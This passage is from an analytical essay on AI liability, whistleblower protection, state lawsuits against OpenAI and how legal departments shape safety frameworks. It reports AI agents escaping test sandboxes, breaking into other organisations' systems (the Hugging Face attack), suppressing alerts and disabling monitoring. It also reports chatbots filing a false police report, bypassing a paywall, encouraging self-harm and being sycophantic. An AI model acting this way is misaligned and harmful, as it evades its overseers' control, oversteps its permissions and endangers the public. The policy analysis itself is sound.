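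Wang also says she asked OpenAI to remove her access to the inbox nearly a year earlier, and that it never did. OpenAI said it had no problem with her having access, which makes the reason she was given harder to understand. If she is right, OpenAI failed to follow a basic part of its own security standard, which is to remove access that a person no longer needs.

The company has legitimate concerns too. An employee who passes a secret model design to an outsider is an insider threat in the ordinary sense, even if he means well, because he can't control where the information goes next. Disappearing messages also make it impossible to check afterwards whether a conversation was innocent. Korbak replies that they are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a fair defense for private chats but less convincing for work with an auditor.

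Clear rules about what staff may tell auditors would prevent much of this, and Korbak has asked for them. Anthropic has set some. It gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it thought too likely to leak. Under that rule, staff at least know what they may share. But model architecture is the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers. An auditor could perhaps test whether a model's written reasoning still reveals what it is doing, without learning how the model is built.

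The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, the company announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR.

### Whistleblower protection

Earlier cases at OpenAI were similar. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The same year, Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

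*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains why the law gave Kokotajlo little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. An employee who thinks a new model will be impossible to monitor may have no violation to report.

California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. She can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.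 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The protection excludes contractors, although they may have the same access to models as employees. It also does not cover employees' reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak and Balesni might be able to claim protection for the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, but would find it harder to do so for their messages to Greenblatt.

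A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November.

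The federal bill would also protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Suppose a contractor notices that forty people who left a project months ago can still open the model's weights. The federal bill would protect him if he reported this, but SB 53 would not. His report might prevent a theft by alerting the company to a lapse that its own access reviews had missed.

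## Is legal exposure part of safety work?

A contractor who reports forty forgotten access permissions might prevent a theft, but the report might also give officials grounds to investigate the company. The developer has to manage that legal exposure, but doing so well doesn't necessarily make anyone else safer.

Suppose an engineer warns her colleagues by email that agents keep escaping from a test environment. A lawyer who cared only about lawsuits might tell staff to stop putting such warnings in writing, which would leave a court with less evidence but wouldn't stop the escapes. A better lawyer would persuade the company to stop the test, which would protect both the company and the people its agents might attack. Publishing a full account of the escapes would help other developers avoid the same mistake but make the company easier to sue.

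### Six kinds of legal exposure

The main reason to count liability as part of safety is that it makes developers pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do will probably spend more on containing them. But companies can avoid some legal claims without making anything safer, so the table's last column gives an assessment of how far each kind of claim protects the public.

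| Kind of exposure | What the other side argues | Example | Does avoiding the claim protect the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The company misled or mistreated its customers | Eight states' suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes, if the company fixes the product and not just its advertising |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct endangers a whole community | California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Usually, because the company has to remove the danger |
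| Product liability and wrongful death | A bad design or a missing warning hurt or killed someone | Kristie Carrier's suit against OpenAI, June 2026 | More through better design than through warnings |
| Computer intrusion | Someone entered a system without permission | Allegations about OpenAI's agents within the states' suits | Yes, if the company contains its agents |
| Copyright | The company copied protected works | Authors' suit against Anthropic, settled in 2025 | Hardly |
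| Statements to investors | The company misled people who bought its shares | Anthropic's share offering, where such claims could arise | Only indirectly |

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. That is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's AI safety law, SB 53. A legal department that ranked risks only by expected cost might therefore give copyright infringement a much higher priority than a skipped safety test.

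Computer-intrusion laws are awkward to apply to AI agents because legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. They generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission. If an agent breaks in and nobody told it to, a prosecutor has to connect the break-in to something a person knew or intended. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states accuse OpenAI's agents of computer crimes in suits that are mainly about misleading safety claims. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

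### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, bringing two claims over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents.

The first claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a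 flawed environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which is conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that careless tests could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than they are worth to society. California objects to the way OpenAI ran its tests, and OpenAI could probably have learned just as much with someone watching the agents. OpenAI could reply that hacking tests have great social value, since without them nobody would know what safeguards a model needs, but that would not address the way it ran them.

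OpenAI told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Outsiders can't tell, and the state blames OpenAI for that. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

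OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

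Pusateri is right that OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. In November 2026, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to access Georgia's vote count data. If other developers also lose control of their agents, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it does little to defend OpenAI's own testing.

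#### What the state could win

California asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves at trial. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would each pay $200,000, for a total of $400,000, which would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size.

The total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted the whole Hugging Face attack as one violation, the penalty for it would be $2,500 per defendant. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that took part, the penalty would be $1.75 million. The state also alleges deception, so it could try to count each customer who received a misleading statement about safety. A million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. California would have to persuade the court to count that way and then prove the violations, so the size of the penalty is still uncertain.

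An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, could matter more than the money. For example, a judge might order OpenAI to monitor every test in which a model can use tools. OpenAI has already promised much of this, but it can drop a promise by revising a document. It would need the court's permission to stop following an injunction. A detailed order could become outdated, however, because precautions that suit the models of 2026 may be wrong two years later.

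California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This could cost far more than the penalties, but the profits are difficult to calculate because a hacking test doesn't earn money directly. The state might argue that OpenAI won customers through misleading claims about safety, or that it saved money by leaving tests unmonitored. Companies have much less reason to skimp on safety if they expect to lose whatever they save.

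Neither of the laws cited in the complaint's title is specific to AI. The events of July fit poorly with SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, but Bonta could sue under the general laws without waiting for the legislature to widen those definitions. General laws can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but a developer may learn what the law required only after a judge has ruled.

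### Suits over chatbots

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, including claims addressed to parents. The states give examples in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data and to its rating of the app as suitable at ages 12 and 13. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

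Florida had sued in June. The state Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI organisations and, personally, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, which the Attorney General's Office says prosecutors opened after reviewing ChatGPT conversations with the gunman in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University.

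Families and individual users are suing too. Kristie Carrier brought a case in June over the death of Alice Carrier. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. A design claim puts more useful pressure on a company than a claim about warnings, because OpenAI might have to change how its model responds to people in distress, whereas it could address a claim about warnings by adding small print that a desperate person is unlikely to read.

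The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry could end without any charge, but unlike the states' suits against OpenAI, it covers several developers.

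Safety frameworks mostly leave out the harms in these chatbot cases because each harm is too small to count as a catastrophe. Courts have no such minimum, so a single death is enough to bring a company before a jury. Liability may therefore do more than any framework to make a company act on such harms.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Liability is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion in damage, its owners would lose $1 trillion and other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion. Insurance doesn't solve this. Platkin LLP cites a filing with American securities regulators in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

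Anthropic made that statement because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. Its original filing spends 93 of its 335 pages (about 28 per cent) on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX spent 38 of more than 250 pages (roughly 15 per cent) on risks.

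The risks listed in Anthropic's IPO filing include capability, operational, insider and legal risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports warnings that criminals could use the models to develop weapons and that staff could disable safeguards by accident. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, CBS News describes a warning that hostile actors might get jobs at Anthropic under false identities. Anthropic also expects that people could sue it over harm its models cause.

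The filing covers a wider range of risks than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, probably partly because of the threat of lawsuits. But it is a poor model for a safety framework. In it, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, which protects the company if they fail without committing it to anything. An investor can respond to that warning by not buying shares, but someone who lives near a hospital that an agent might attack has no similar choice.

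### Who owns the framework inside OpenAI

OpenAI did not include its legal department among the teams listed in its 2023 framework, but the department has a central role in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet "baseline legal requirements". Chapter 6 makes OpenAI's American operating company responsible for complying with SB 53 and its Irish company for complying with the European Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes.

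Under Chapter 7, the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the company's executives can propose updates to the framework. The legal department oversees the process and decides with other staff which updates are needed to keep the framework "state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose". Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish company's board.

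OpenAI also reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. The legal department considers possible reasons to change it, such as new laws, new model capabilities, better safeguards and incidents at other companies. The company promises to draw up a plan to correct any failure it finds to follow the European Code, but it makes no equivalent promise for California.

Lawyers therefore look after the document, while the Safety Advisory Group still advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. This makes sense because lawyers know the deadlines, and a careless word in a document with legal force can be expensive. But the legal department's usual job is to protect the company, and here it also helps decide whether a safety document is technically up to date. Suppose the head of preparedness wanted to promise that OpenAI would monitor every hacking test, but the general counsel feared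 that one missed test would bring a lawsuit. OpenAI doesn't specify in these chapters how it would settle that disagreement.

Lawsuits themselves are not among the framework's four systemic risks. This is sensible because a fine paid by OpenAI does not endanger the public. Complaints are still useful to safety staff. If several families describe the same dangerous pattern in a chatbot's replies, the people who train the model should hear about it as soon as the lawyers do.

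### Do lawsuits make companies promise less?

If a company promises to monitor every test in which a model can use tools, a single unmonitored test makes that promise false, and a state can call it deceptive. If the company had written that it "may monitor tests where appropriate", the same lapse would not make the statement false. A cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording, and critics of liability worry that lawsuits will gradually fill frameworks with it.

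The worry has a basis, because the plaintiffs have drawn heavily on what the companies published. California relies on OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring. The eight states cite OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it never fulfilled.

Plaintiffs also use developers' own admissions as evidence. The Associated Press notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Florida quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its GPT-4o model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Anthropic wrote its warning about insurance partly to avoid one kind of lawsuit, and within days plaintiffs were using it as evidence in another kind.

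People who favour liability can answer that a promise nobody can enforce is worth little. A company that broke its pledge on computing power would once have faced only bad press, and now it has to defend itself in court. A developer that deleted every promise from its website could still lose a lawsuit. A deception claim needs a misleading statement, but claims of nuisance, negligence and defective design depend mainly on what the company did. The developer would also struggle to sell its models to banks and hospitals, which want assurances about safety.

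The frameworks partly support the critics. OpenAI's governance framework makes weaker promises about internal use and halting development than its Preparedness Framework does. But legal duties also made OpenAI list more risks in the governance framework, even though it promised less about some of them. The two documents also have different purposes, and the Preparedness Framework already used cautious phrases such as "may require additional approvals" months before SB 53 became law.

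Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the critics' argument, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Google made its baseline for the speed of AI research vaguer before the law took effect. Its lawyers may have been preparing for the law, or the company may have wanted more freedom.

OpenAI's recent behaviour counts against the idea that lawsuits silence companies. It published the report about disabled monitoring in early October, while Florida's suit was under way. About a month later, after eight more states had sued, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, though it could have delayed both publications.

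There is equally little proof that the lawsuits have made OpenAI keep its promises. The company paused training and extended its monitoring in the summer, before California served its subpoena in the autumn. Fear of future lawsuits may have contributed, but the attack alone is enough to explain the changes. On this evidence, liability has probably made companies more careful about wording, and competition has probably weakened the promises more than liability has.

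The law could reduce the conflict by treating promises and admissions differently. Holding a company to a promise it used to win customers is fair, but a prompt and honest account of an accident deserves more protection because other developers can learn from it. American aviation has worked this way for decades. A pilot who quickly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 offers a little of this protection by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims, but the exemption doesn't cover suits under the Unfair Competition Law.
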